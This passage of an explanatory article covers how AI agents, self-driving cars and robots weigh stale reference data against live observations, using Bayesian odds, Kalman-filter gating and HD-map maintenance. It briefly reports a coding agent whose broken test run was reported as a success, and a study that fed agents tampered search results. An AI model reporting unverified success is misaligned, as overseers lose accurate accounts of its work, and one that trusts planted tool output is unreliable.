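# When an AI agent's reference data contradicts what it observes

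## What does it mean for reference data to contradict an observation?

Suppose a self-driving car's stored map marks the right-hand lane as open, but its camera shows a row of cones across it. The car's software has to decide whether the lane is open before the car reaches the cones. Other AI agents (systems that take actions toward a goal, such as programs that write code or search the web) face the same problem whenever stored or supplied information disagrees with what they can check for themselves.

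Waymo (2020), which runs driverless taxis, compared its maps to memory for the car. Staff first drive sensor-equipped vehicles down each street by hand. They turn the recordings into a map, then test and verify it before sending it to the rest of the fleet. On the road, the software compares live sensor data with the map, so a car can recognise a road closure that the map lacks and change its route. Waymo's current website describes the same process.

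In this example, the map is the reference and the camera image is the observation. A *reference* is information from a source other than present observation, such as a map, a database, a document or the output of a tool. An *observation* is what the agent takes in now from the thing itself, through a sensor, an image or the result of its own action. They *conflict* when they support incompatible answers to the same question about the same moment. A reference is *stale* if it was correct when recorded but the world has since changed. It is *certified* if a responsible body checked and approved it at a stated time, though it may no longer be correct.

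*High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that sorts road information into layers by how fast it changes. Vehicle positions change within seconds, fallen trees appear within minutes, lane closures come and go within hours, and lanes and traffic rules last for days or longer. A map that holds only the slowest layer records that a lane exists, and traffic cones blocking that lane do not contradict the record. They contradict the software only if it infers from the map that a car may drive in the lane now.

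### Accuracy, age and official standing

A reference can be official but wrong, or old but still right, and aviation defines these properties separately. ASBU for Future's *Aeronautical Data Quality* (2022), a presentation for an international aviation seminar, defines accuracy as how closely a value conforms to the true one, and timeliness as confidence that the data applies to the period of its intended use. Integrity is the assurance that nobody has lost or altered the data since its origin, so a wrong coordinate that travels unaltered from the surveyor to the cockpit has perfect integrity. Official standing is also separate. The glossary of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, repeats the international definition of an official aeronautical publication, which depends on whether a state issued or authorised it. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part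 I* (2023) reports that engineers who assess driving maps also score accuracy and timeliness separately.

The date on a nautical chart gives little idea of the age of any one depth on it. *How accurate are nautical charts?*, from NOAA, the US government's chart maker, reported that about half of the agency's depth information came from surveys before 1940, and that some depths in Alaska may go back to Captain Cook in 1778. One chart can combine depths measured in 1890 with a weighted line and a sextant with depths measured in 2000 with modern sonar. The Australian Hydrographic Office's *Accuracy and reliability of Paper Nautical Charts* (2026) explains the remedy, which is to give each area a "zone of confidence" grade. The grades run from A1 for the best modern surveys to D for poor or missing ones, with U for areas that nobody has formally assessed. The weakest criterion sets the grade,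 so precise positions cannot make up for a survey that missed much of the seabed.

The age of reference data is weak evidence of whether it is still correct. A depth that surveyors measured over solid rock in 1890 may still be right, while other data can become wrong quickly. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a guidance file for AI coding agents that became outdated when the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. The file still listed version 18 for the next 13 days.

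Whether reference data counts as accurate also depends on how it is used. Before satellite positioning, NOAA's cartographers were satisfied with a position fix whose three lines formed a triangle with 40-metre sides. For a crew with GPS, an error of 10 or 15 metres on the chart is too large. GPS lets the crew detect errors that were already in the old charts.

### Five causes of disagreement

When a self-driving car's software reports cones across a lane that its map shows as open, several causes could produce much the same disagreement. Road works may have begun that morning, or the lane may never have been open to cars. The software may have mistaken something else for cones. The car may be on a parallel street, so the map entry and the image are of different lanes. Someone may also have placed the cones as a prank or altered the map.

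A reference goes stale when the world changes and the reference doesn't. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) traces an example in pyflow, a tool for analysing programs. Coding agents load the project's instruction file at the start of each session, and one line of it gives the command for running a set of tests. The command worked until July 2026, when the tests moved to another folder. The maintainers edited the file twice afterwards but left the old path in place. Such neglect is common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories (stores of project files) in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after their first version. Changes to roads are also hard to keep up with, and *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem.

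Other references are wrong from the start. In January 2013 the US Navy minesweeper USS Guardian ran aground on Tubbataha Reef in the Philippines. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) had misplaced the reef on a digital chart. *How a Misplaced Reef on a Digital Chart Helped Destroy a Navy Minesweeper* (Nextgov, 2013) reports that the agency's director blamed the error on faulty commercial satellite imagery. NGA slides give the offset as 7.7 nautical miles and show the reef in its correct place on the agency's own paper chart. They also list a lighthouse on the reef with a range of 15 nautical miles. The commander of the U.S. Pacific Fleet concluded that the watch team had disregarded visual cues, electronic cues and alarms. Checking a second chart or looking at the horizon could have revealed the error, but checking the chart's date would not have, because the reef had not moved.

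*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to sort a dataset of 5,781 conflicts. It classes a conflict as temporal if every piece of evidence was true at some time, and as misinformation if any piece was never true. This distinction is useful because dates can settle a temporal conflict but are little help against a statement that was never true.

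Sometimes the observation is wrong. Waymo's mapping teams found hundreds of mannequins outside shops in Los Angeles that software could mistake for pedestrians about to cross. They also found shop shutters with lowered kerbs that look almost like driveways. A map can prevent that confusion by recording which openings are real driveways. Software can also miss what is in plain view. In May 2026 seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, gives failure to recognise the construction zone as one possible reason.

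An agent that works on a computer can misread the result of its own action. One coding agent ran pyflow's outdated test command, which pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so no test ran. The system still reported success because the agent had passed the output through a second command that keeps only the last lines.

Sometimes both sources are right but describe different things or times. One document about "Jordan" may concern the basketball player and another a university teacher of the same name. Two doctors may give different diagnoses because one names a broad syndrome and the other the specific germ behind it. Yang and colleagues include both patterns in their dataset, and *ConflictBank* (2024) lists words with several meanings as one of three prevalent causes of conflict, along with misinformation and change over time. On charts, the same rock can have different coordinates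 under the 1927 and 1983 North American datums, the frames from which surveyors measure latitude and longitude. By the strict definition these are not conflicts, because the sources answer different questions. The agent has to notice this, since choosing one source over the other would be a mistake.

Someone may also have tampered with a source. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists crafted misinformation, along with noise and outdated documents, among the reasons why texts supplied to an AI model contradict each other. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) staged such tampering by rewriting web search results so that a question about the German chancellor returned the name of a former one, Olaf Scholz. An agent could hardly tell from the text alone whether the result was forged or the page was old. Since an agent seldom knows what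 caused a contradiction, it has to weigh how probable each cause is.

### The systems involved

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants run on such models. During training, the model also picks up facts. Given the words "The capital of Hungary is", it will probably continue with "Budapest", an example from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). The model's *parametric memory* is what it can recall without consulting a document, and is named after its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *context* is the text and images the model is given when it answers, including the question.

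*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, adds newer or more specialised facts to the context. A search program fetches documents that seem relevant to the question, and the model can draw on both these documents and its parametric memory when it answers. The two can disagree, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a common cause.

A *tool-using agent* is a language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine, a database, a calculator or another model, and continue its work using their output, called the *tool return*. The agent chooses which tools to call, so it can often seek more evidence when a return looks doubtful, unlike a model that answers from a fixed set of documents.

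A *vision-language model*, or VLM, takes both images and text as input and can answer questions about a photograph. The image and the text may disagree. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a clear blue sky beside a passage that describes the sky as grey. The paper lists noisy sensors, deliberate attacks and human error as possible causes.

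An *HD map* (high-definition map) is a road map that engineers make in advance for machines to read. It records lane boundaries, centre lines, signs and traffic lights, and people in the industry generally expect it to be accurate to within 10 to 20 centimetres. Wijaya and colleagues explain that it reaches farther than the car's own sensors, covering the road more than 200 metres ahead and around corners, in any weather.

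### Why the roles shift

A document can be either the reference data or the observation in these conflicts. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that match has Argentina as champion in its parametric memory, and a retrieved match report is the newer evidence that should correct it. Fouilhé and colleagues, who give this example, add that the context should not always override the model's memory, because attackers can plant false statements in the context.

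The roles are reversed for the instruction files of coding agents. The file also reaches the model as text in its context, but it records an earlier state of the project, while the code the agent opens is the current observation. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the file prescribed one coding convention and the existing code used another. Two agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices. One of them, Claude Code, pointed out the disagreement in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. These choices are harder to call errors than relying on a wrong date would be, because a line such as "use print for messages" may be an outdated description of the code or a deliberate rule for new code.

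The same document can be the newer evidence in one comparison and the older evidence in another. For example, a notice of road works from this morning is newer than a map from last year but older than a camera image taken this second.

| Setting | Reference | How it usually fails | Observation | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | HD map | Road works or new markings make it stale | Camera, radar and laser readings | Short range, bad weather, misread objects |
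| Language model with RAG | Parametric memory | Facts change after training | None; the retrieved document stands in for one | The document is outdated, false or planted |
| Tool-using agent | Tool return | Plausible but wrong content | Result of the agent's own check, if it makes one | The agent skips the check or misreads the result |
| Coding agent | Instruction file | The code changes and the file does not | Current code and command results | A failed command looks like a success |
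| VLM | Accompanying text | Human error or corrupted wording | Image | Blur, noise or deliberate alteration |
| Household robot | Its record of where things are | Objects move | Camera image or feedback after an action | The robot misperceives the scene or ignores the feedback |

When a model's memory conflicts with a document, the model compares two statements and perceives nothing directly. In a typical experiment, it reads that the capital of Poland is London and then has to name the capital of Poland. It has no view that fog or a truck could block, and it cannot move closer to check. The results of such experiments therefore apply only partly to cars and robots. They can show whether a model gives up an old answer when it reads a new one, but not how it would treat a measurement that may itself be wrong.

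*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out household tasks in simulated environments. To separate reasoning from perception, the researchers described the surroundings to the agents in written sentences. Even so, an agent could read that there was a knife on the countertop and then set off to look for a knife. Images may make such lapses more likely. In *Theory of Space* (2026), researchers moved or turned objects after agents had explored a scene, and the agents struggled to replace the old layout with the new one, particularly when they worked from images.

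## How much weight should each source get?

When two sources conflict, an agent should give less weight to the one more likely to be wrong in that case. *Bayes' rule*, a theorem of probability, shows how. The agent starts with the probability that the reference supports (the *prior*), then revises it according to how well each possibility would explain what the agent observes.

Take the car whose map shows a lane as open while its camera software reports a closure. Let C mean that the lane is closed, O that it is open, and R that the software reports a closure. P(C | R) is the probability of C given R. Bayes' rule gives two equations:

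P(C | R) = P(C) × P(R | C) / P(R)

P(O | R) = P(O) × P(R | O) / P(R)

Dividing the first by the second cancels P(R), the overall chance of such a report:

P(C | R) / P(O | R) = [P(C) / P(O)] × [P(R | C) / P(R | O)]

The new odds equal the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% equals odds of 0.25. The prior odds come from the map. The likelihood ratio comes from the camera, and measures how many times as often the software reports a closure when the lane is closed as when it is open. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. If the software detects 90% of closures and gives a false alarm in 1% of open lanes, the ratio is 90.

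Map-keeping software often uses the logarithm of the odds because this turns multiplication into addition. *MTD-Map* (2026), a system for maintaining laser-scanned maps, divides space into small cubes and adds the evidence from each new scan to the log-odds that a cube is occupied.

### How facts go stale

The prior odds depend on the age of the map. The simplest model assumes that a fact has the same small chance of changing every day. If that rate is r per day, the chance that the fact still holds after t days is exp(−r × t), and the chance that it has changed is 1 − exp(−r × t). The formula comes from dividing the period into many short steps and multiplying together the chances that the fact stays true through each one. With a rate of 0.002 a day, the chance of a change is 0.2% after one day, 5.8% after 30 days and 70% after 600 days. Multiplying the rate by the time gives nearly the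 same answer for 30 days, but an impossible 120% for 600 days.

*Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments* (Rosen, Mason and Leonard) applies this idea to robot mapping. Its *persistence filter* tracks the probability that each feature on a map still exists. The filter needs a forecast of how long such features last and two error rates for the detector: how often it misses a feature that is there, and how often it reports one that isn't. The probability falls while the robot is elsewhere. Each detection raises it and each failed detection lowers it, by amounts that depend on the error rates, so one failed detection doesn't necessarily delete the feature from the map.

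Entries that a robot recorded on the same day can go stale at very different speeds. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) lists expected lifetimes for household objects: one day for an apple, one to five years for a sofa and ten years for a fridge. Under the constant-rate model, a week-old record of the apple's position has about a 0.1% chance of still being right, compared with 99.8% for the fridge's.

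Even the type of object is only a rough guide to how long it will stay put. A car waiting at a traffic light will probably leave within tens of seconds, while one in a parking space may stay for hours. *PreSIST* (Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas, 2026) uses this example to argue that the forecast should take in the whole scene. In one version of the system, a vision-language model describes the scene and the object separately. A language model then uses both descriptions to estimate how long it would take for 25% and 75% of comparable objects to move. Those two times determine a survival curve whose risk of change can rise or fall over time, with the constant rate as a special case.

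Rosen and colleagues also let the rate vary, so in an office that closes at night it can drop to zero until morning. Moving targets need a different treatment, because an old sighting of a vehicle is still evidence of where it may be now. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (Schubert, Kamrani and Gustavi, 2025) describes a simulated reconnaissance drone that spreads its belief in a target's presence into the neighbouring squares of the map at every time step.

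### A closed lane, worked through

Suppose 99.9% of the lanes marked as open on a map were open on the day of the survey, and closures then start at a rate of 0.002 per lane per day. After 30 days, the chance that a given lane is still open is 0.999 × exp(−0.06), or 94.1%. That leaves a 5.9% chance of closure, or odds of 0.063. If the camera software then reports a closure, the likelihood ratio of 90 from above raises the odds to 0.063 × 90, or about 5.7, which is an 85% probability that the lane is closed.

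When the map is one day old, the prior chance that the lane is closed is 0.3%. The same report from the same camera raises it to only 21%, so the report is probably a false alarm. A real closure and a false alarm are equally likely when the map is about five days old.

A report that the lane is clear is also evidence. The software reports 10% of closed lanes and 99% of open ones as clear, so the report's likelihood ratio for a closed lane versus an open one is about 0.1.

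| Age of map | Chance of closure before looking | After a "closed" report | After a "clear" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 21% | 0.03% |
| 5 days | 1.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 5.9% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 180 days | 30% | 98% | 4.2% |

The 30% chance of closure after half a year in the last row shows a weakness in the model, which lets lanes close but never reopen. *Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, 2025) deals with this by pairing filters for disappearance with filters for reappearance. If closures in the lane example last ten days on average, the prior chance of closure levels off at about 2% as the map ages. With a 30-day-old map, a "closed" report then means a 63% chance that the lane is closed, instead of 85%.

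### Deciding what to do

The car's decision should depend on both the probability of closure and how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that entering a closed lane is 100 times as bad as slowing down needlessly. If p is the probability that the lane is closed, the average harm is 100 × p for driving on and 1 − p for slowing down. The two are equal when p is 1/101, or about 1%. The car should therefore slow down after a "closed" report whether its map is one day or 30 days old, even though the lane is probably open when the map is one day old.

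The threshold depends on the action. Emergency braking on a fast road can itself cause a crash. If braking needlessly is half as bad as entering a closed lane, the car should brake only when the chance of closure is above one third. It should then brake at 85% but not at 21%, so whether it brakes depends on the age of the map.

Designers of mapping systems face the same choice when they decide how sure the software should be before it changes the map. *FOCUS* (2026), which detects moved or missing objects in simulated warehouses, sets its threshold using runs in which nothing changed, so that false alarms stay at an acceptable rate. Canh and colleagues varied the probability below which their software deletes an object. When they raised it from 0.2 to 1, the share of stale entries left in the map fell from 13.7% to zero, but the rate of premature deletions rose from 4.5% to 95.5%.

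### Blending two measurements

To estimate a continuous quantity, such as the position of a lane line, engineers often use a *Kalman filter*. The filter predicts a value, compares it with a measurement, and moves the prediction part of the way towards the measurement. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents it as one of the standard methods for estimating a robot's state.

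How far it moves depends on the expected error of each. Suppose the prediction comes from a map with a standard deviation (a typical size of error) of 0.1 metres, and the sensor has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Squaring these gives variances of 0.01 and 0.04. The filter's *gain* is the prediction's share of the total variance:

gain = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2

If the sensor places the line 0.6 metres to the left of its position on the map, the filter moves its estimate 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12 metres, to the left. The blended estimate has a standard deviation of 0.089 metres, which makes it a little more certain than the map alone. When both errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Barua and colleagues fitted a similar weighting model to vision-language models.

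Many systems check a measurement before they blend it in. The difference between measurement and prediction is called the *innovation*, and the check compares its square with the total variance:

0.6² / (0.01 + 0.04) = 7.2

If the map and the sensor are as accurate as the filter assumes, this number exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A filter with its limit at 3.84 therefore rejects the reading and leaves the estimate where the map put it. Engineers call this check a *gate*. *FusionCore* (2026), which combines a robot's motion sensors, wheel encoders and GPS, applies one to every measurement.

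Gates exist because sensors sometimes produce wild readings that would pull the estimate far from the truth. According to the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), gates are also useful because spacecraft filters usually approximate curved relationships with straight lines, and a very large correction would take them outside the range where the approximation works. The handbook calls gating unnecessary in a purely linear filter.

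### How a gate can protect a stale map

Now suppose a road crew repainted the line 0.6 metres to the left last week. The sensor is right and the map is out of date, but the gate rejects the reading because the filter still assumes the map's error is 0.1 metres, as it was on the day of the survey. The gate will reject the next reading for the same reason, so the filter discards the evidence that could have shown the map was out of date.

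The outcome changes if the filter allows for the map's age. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for the map, the check gives 0.36 / 0.29, or about 1.2, and the reading passes. The gain rises to 0.86, so the estimate moves 0.52 metres towards the true position. In this example, the reading would pass with any map standard deviation above about 0.23 metres. Overstating the map's accuracy narrows the gate and shrinks the correction from any reading that passes.

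A filter that tests and rejects readings one at a time also ignores any pattern among them. A single disagreement of 0.6 metres could be a fluke. But if ten readings with independent errors disagree by an average of 0.6 metres, the comparable figure is about 26, which is very hard to explain by sensor noise.

A surprising reading does not show which part is faulty. Gustafsson and Hendeby, in *Kalman Filter Properties*, list wrong models, drifting or miscalibrated sensors, stray readings and numerical errors as possible causes. They advise redesigning the filter if its model of the world or of the sensor is wrong, and restarting it after a sensor or numerical error.

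Gating can also mislead engineers who check how well a filter is working. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) proves that accepted readings fall closer to the filter's predictions, on average, than the full set does, even when every assumption in the filter is correct. By the paper's formula, a 95% gate on a single quantity cuts the average squared innovation by about 24%. An engineer who tunes the filter on accepted readings alone will conclude that the sensor is more precise than it is. The gate then tightens and rejects more good readings.

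Overconfident filters are common in practice. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026), a critique of methods that let robots map a place while locating themselves in it, describes how a filter's stated uncertainty can diverge from its real error. Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, measured this gap in four filters that track a ground vehicle's movement with laser scans and motion sensors. Across 67 recorded tracks, the stated variances were between 100 and 10 million times too small. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, a filter's position estimate was kilometres off, with a stated uncertainty of centimetres.

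### Recovering from misplaced confidence

Forcing a reading through after several rejections in a row will sometimes make things worse, because repeated rejections can come from a faulty sensor as well as from a stale map. *PadLoc* (2026), a method for finding a position on a floor plan, tested this because its gate occasionally left the system confidently wrong and unable to recover. Letting one ungated update through after three fully rejected ones did not help. The success rate fell from 93.1% to 89.7% in the shorter of two tests, a difference of one run, and stayed at 94.7% in the longer test.

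If a filter has begun to reject data because its calculated uncertainty is too low, but its estimate still seems sound, Carpenter and D'Souza recommend the more selective remedy of resetting the uncertainty and keeping the estimate. New measurements can then pass the gate and correct the estimate. They also recommend giving operators a three-way switch for each type of measurement, to apply the gate, reject everything, or accept everything.

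A robot that has just moved an object has an even better reason to reset, because it made the change itself. *Navigate or Relocate?* (Zhang, Zhu and Kantaros, 2026) describes a simulated robot that clears its path by carrying boxes aside. Its mapping program, Hydra, builds up evidence about each spot from repeated camera views. If forty views have placed a box in one spot, and the program assumes a static world, it may take about forty views without the box to cancel them. After each relocation, the researchers therefore moved the box on the map and erased the evidence Hydra had accumulated at the affected spots. The robot reached its goal in 84% of 25 trials. The failures came from misjudged object positions and from boxes that the software had merged into one. There were no matching trials that kept the old evidence, so the success rate doesn't show how much the reset helped.

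*FOCUS* applies a similar reset when it has only inferred a change. Once the evidence of a change passes a threshold, it clears the object's region of the map and rebuilds that region from recent camera frames.

### Sources that share their errors

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the sources' errors are independent. Suppose two databases each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and the odds start out even. If their compilers checked the fact separately, agreement between them gives odds of 9 × 9, or 81 to 1. If one compiler copied the entry from the other, the second database would show the same answer whether it was right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many copies there are. An agent that finds the same claim on five web pages therefore needs to know where each page got it.

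Sources can also partly overlap. In an example from Rønning and colleagues, a vehicle records 1,000 successive scores of its position error, and each score closely resembles the one before (a correlation of 0.99). Treating the scores as independent gives their average a margin of error of ±0.06 centimetres. The correct margin is ±0.83 centimetres, because the thousand scores contain about as much information as six independent ones. The researchers traced the four filters' overconfidence to a similar mistake, in which the software treats each laser scan as containing more new information than it does.

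Agreement is weak evidence when two systems rely on the same map or calibration, since a shared error shifts both answers in the same direction. A large disagreement is more informative. Rønning and colleagues prove that if two estimates differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one of the systems is overconfident, provided their errors don't tend to run in opposite directions. Engineers can run this test without knowing the true position, but it does not identify which system is overconfident.

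When facts tend to change together, finding that one is outdated can help identify others that are. Nobre, Heckman and colleagues point out that neighbouring features on a map often last similarly long, and they built this into their model of how maps change. If the camera shows that one lane line has moved, the car should also trust the map less about the adjacent lines. Likewise, any other line in pyflow's instruction file that pointed to the old test folder would have become outdated on the same day as the test command.

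### The value of another look

An agent can often gather more evidence before it acts. The benefit is how much the evidence reduces the average loss from the agent's decision, which is zero unless some possible result would change that decision.

With the 30-day-old map, the chance of closure is 5.9% before any camera report. That is above the 1% threshold, so a car without a camera should slow down every time, for an average loss of 0.94 (counting one needless slowdown as 1). A car with a camera can keep its speed after a "clear" report, because the chance of closure is then only 0.6%. Its average loss is 0.60, nearly all of it from closures the camera misses.

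A second look after a "closed" report is less obviously useful, because the car should stay slow whatever the second report is. With the one-day-old map, the first report gives a 21% chance of closure. A second, independent "closed" report would raise it to 96%, while a "clear" report would lower it to 2.7%, which is still above the threshold. Two clear reports in a row would lower it to 0.3% and let the car speed up again. Slowing down is a good first response partly because it gives the car time for those extra looks.

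These figures assume that errors in separate observations are independent. Two frames a fraction of a second apart will probably contain the same glare or the same misleading object, so the second adds little information. A view from another angle or a reading from another kind of sensor adds more. An agent must also distinguish between seeing that an object is absent and being unable to see its place. Canh and colleagues record a miss only when the object's place was in view and the software did not find the object there. They leave the record unchanged if the place was hidden.

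A software agent can often take a second look with very little effort. The coding agent that ran pyflow's outdated test command could have listed the folder's contents, or read the command's full output instead of only the last few lines. Better evidence may also help more than better forecasts. In one of their checks, Canh and colleagues gave their filter the true rate at which each simulated object moved, and its predictions scored no better than with learned rates. They concluded that further improvement was more likely to come from better evidence.

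### What if nobody knows how reliable the sources are?

All these calculations need numbers that an agent rarely has. The camera's false-alarm rate may be 1% in daylight and much higher in rain, and a web page comes with no error rate. A critic could argue that invented numbers make guesses look more precise than they are, and that a simple order of precedence, such as "the camera overrides the map", is easier to check and harder to get badly wrong.

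Canh and colleagues' results give this objection some support. They scored predictions of whether objects would stay in place, with lower scores being better. On 120 simulated sequences of visits to homes, their hand-set table of lifetimes scored 0.545, while a single rate for all objects, tuned on other data, scored 0.341. Some of the table's error came from software that misidentified objects, but even with correct labels it scored 0.390. Their own method, which estimates each object's rate from the histories of similar-looking ones, scored best at 0.265. But when they took it from simulation to five real rooms where people rearranged objects between almost every visit, it did badly, scoring 1.528. After they retuned both methods on the other rooms, their method scored 0.498, still worse than the single rate's 0.427.

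But an order of precedence also depends on reliability figures, even though they are unstated. In the lane example, "believe the camera over the map" is correct only if the map is more than about five days old. Someone who adopts that rule, or its opposite, has made an assumption about the map's age, the rate of closures and the camera's errors, and has no figure to revise when conditions change. A map whose entries never expire is an extreme case, since every entry is treated as certain for ever. In the simulated homes it scored 2.470, the worst of all the methods. In the five real rooms, the researchers replaced that certainty with a probability fitted to data from the other rooms, and the map scored 0.445, slightly better than their own method with the same kind of correction (0.487).

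Rough figures are often enough to choose an action. With the one-day-old map, the car should slow down after a "closed" report even if the camera's false-alarm rate is 27% instead of 1%. It should also slow down even if no closures have begun since the survey, because the map's original errors alone put the chance of closure at 8%. When one mistake is far worse than the other, a simple rule such as "slow down if either source shows a closure" gives nearly the same results as the full calculation. The calculation shows how wrong the figures would have to be before the rule failed. A rule may also be based on something other than accuracy, such as an official's right to decide.

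When the answer does depend on an uncertain figure, the agent can try a range of values and look again if they lead to different actions. It can also record how much it doesn't know. Schubert and colleagues store two numbers for each square of their map, one for the evidence that a target is there and one for the evidence that the square is empty. The two need not add up to 100%, and the drone treats the remainder as still unknown.

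## How do self-driving cars check their maps against the road?

A self-driving car uses its HD map to work out where it is, where it may drive and which rules apply there. If the road has changed since the map was made, the car can get any of these wrong.

The car has to find its position before it can use the rest of the map. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. GPS gives a position accurate to within metres, which is enough to fetch the right piece of the map. The software then picks out lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings in the camera images, pairs them with the same features on the map, and looks for the position that brings the pairs closest together. On public recordings of city drives, the estimated position was off by an average of 12 centimetres sideways and 59 centimetres lengthways.

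This step becomes less accurate if a feature has changed since the survey, because the car may line itself up with something that is no longer there. Du and colleagues tested two versions of their software on recordings that include real road changes. The average sideways error was 16.3 centimetres when the software used every map feature and 12.5 centimetres when it first excluded those it classified as outdated.

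Once the car has its position, the map shows where it may drive. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, compare this to legal "rails" through open space. The map also supplies rules that a camera could easily miss. For example, Waymo maps San Francisco's Safety Zones, where passengers board buses and streetcars. Unless a sign states otherwise, a car may not pass a stopped bus there at more than 10 miles an hour.

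Map data can also help the car interpret what it senses. For example, the map may show that side traffic at a junction has a stop sign. If the sensors detect a car coming from that side too fast to stop, the software can react early. Waymo compares its system to a driver who has used the same road hundreds of times and mostly needs to watch what moves. The software gets the permanent features from the map, so it can concentrate on other road users. This is safe only if those features haven't changed, so the car still has to check them.

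### After the car finds a change

When Waymo's software detects a change, the car can reroute and notify the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. Most of this process is automated, but Waymo's mapping team checks some changes before the other cars receive them. Waymo updates the map for lasting changes, such as a new crossing or an extra lane added to a wide road.

The extra check is useful because other cars use the shared observation as reference data, and if the first car was wrong, they will be wrong too. Waymo's 2020 account includes no rates for missed changes or false alarms. The company has since described wider sharing. Waymo (2023) covers software that learns from road events across the whole fleet. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) announces a pilot in which the cars detect potholes and the navigation company Waze passes the locations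 to cities and state transport departments, alongside reports from its own users.

Rerouting is less useful for a truck on a highway than for a taxi in a city with many parallel streets. *Navigating construction*, a post by the self-driving truck developer Kodiak, argues that a company can rescue a stuck robotaxi fairly easily and send later cars another way, but a truck has to be able to get through the work zone. Kodiak therefore designed its software to locate the truck from lane markings and other cues, with maps as an aid. In a new work zone, the truck can follow the lane markings instead of the map. It then corrects the map and shares the correction with the other trucks. Kodiak can send these updates over the air because the maps have a fairly low resolution.

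Lane markings can also be out of date. Kodiak notes that crews often paint new lines without covering the old ones. Its video of a truck in a work zone shows dots down the middle of the lane that may be left over from earlier lines. The truck drives through smoothly, but it already had an updated map of the zone, so the video doesn't show how well the software drives without one.

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, defended detailed maps in Robohub's *Robocars driving when the map is wrong* (2015). He argued that what the sensors detect always differs from the map, since the map doesn't include other cars or pedestrians. A self-driving car has to avoid those anyway, and it will avoid a traffic cone or a flagman in the same way. So even when the map is wrong, the car can tell from its sensors where not to go, but it still has to work out where to go instead.

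Templeton thought a car could usually find the right path by following new lane markings or the vehicle in front. If that failed, a passenger could point to the path on a screen, or a remote helper could draw one for the next 100 metres. To estimate how rarely all of this would fail, he assumed that road authorities log 99% of work zones in advance. He also assumed that, of the cars that come first to an unlogged zone, 90% carry a passenger who can help, and 99% of the empty ones have a data connection. A car would then be without help in one zone out of 100,000. If it could still find its way 99.9% of the time, it would fail in one zone out of 100 million.

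Templeton offered these percentages as guesses for readers to adjust, and multiplying them assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A larger problem is that a car can ask for help only if it first recognises that it needs it. The Waymo cars that drove into freeway work zones may not have recognised them. The company's recall report to NHTSA gives another possible reason, that the software put too much priority on avoiding other hazards. In that case, the sensors may have detected the closed areas before the cars drove into them.

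Templeton also proposed a law that would remove some conflicts. A new road sign would have no legal force, at least for robots, until the crew installing it had entered it in a government database. Until then, a car that followed the database instead of the sign would be driving correctly.

### Detecting an outdated map

Templeton's argument works best for cones, barriers and other objects that a car must not hit. It works less well for a repainted lane line, which doesn't block the car's path. Lambert and Hays make a similar division. They leave temporary closures to object-detection software and study lasting changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings. Their software checks at regular intervals along a drive whether the map still matches the road.

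To find real changes, the researchers searched thousands of hours of recordings that a fleet of self-driving cars made over more than nine months in six North American cities. One panel of reviewers identified possible changes, another confirmed them and a third described them. The finished dataset has 1,000 recordings of 30 to 90 seconds each, 200 of which contain a real change.

Lambert and Hays also estimated how often maps go out of date, by dividing each city into squares with 30-metre sides. Over five months, lanes or crossings changed in 0.68% of the squares in Pittsburgh and 0.07% of those in Palo Alto. At the Pittsburgh rate, an average square would change about once every 60 years. The figures cover only ordinary city streets that the fleet visited at least five times, and exclude temporary closures.

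Since nobody can predict where the next change will happen, real examples are hard to collect, and the researchers saved all of theirs for testing. For training they took recordings with an accurate map and altered the map, which is much easier than faking camera images. They used six kinds of alteration:

- adding a crossing
- deleting a crossing
- adding a bicycle lane
- deleting a lane line
- changing a line's colour
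- changing a line's pattern, for example from double to single

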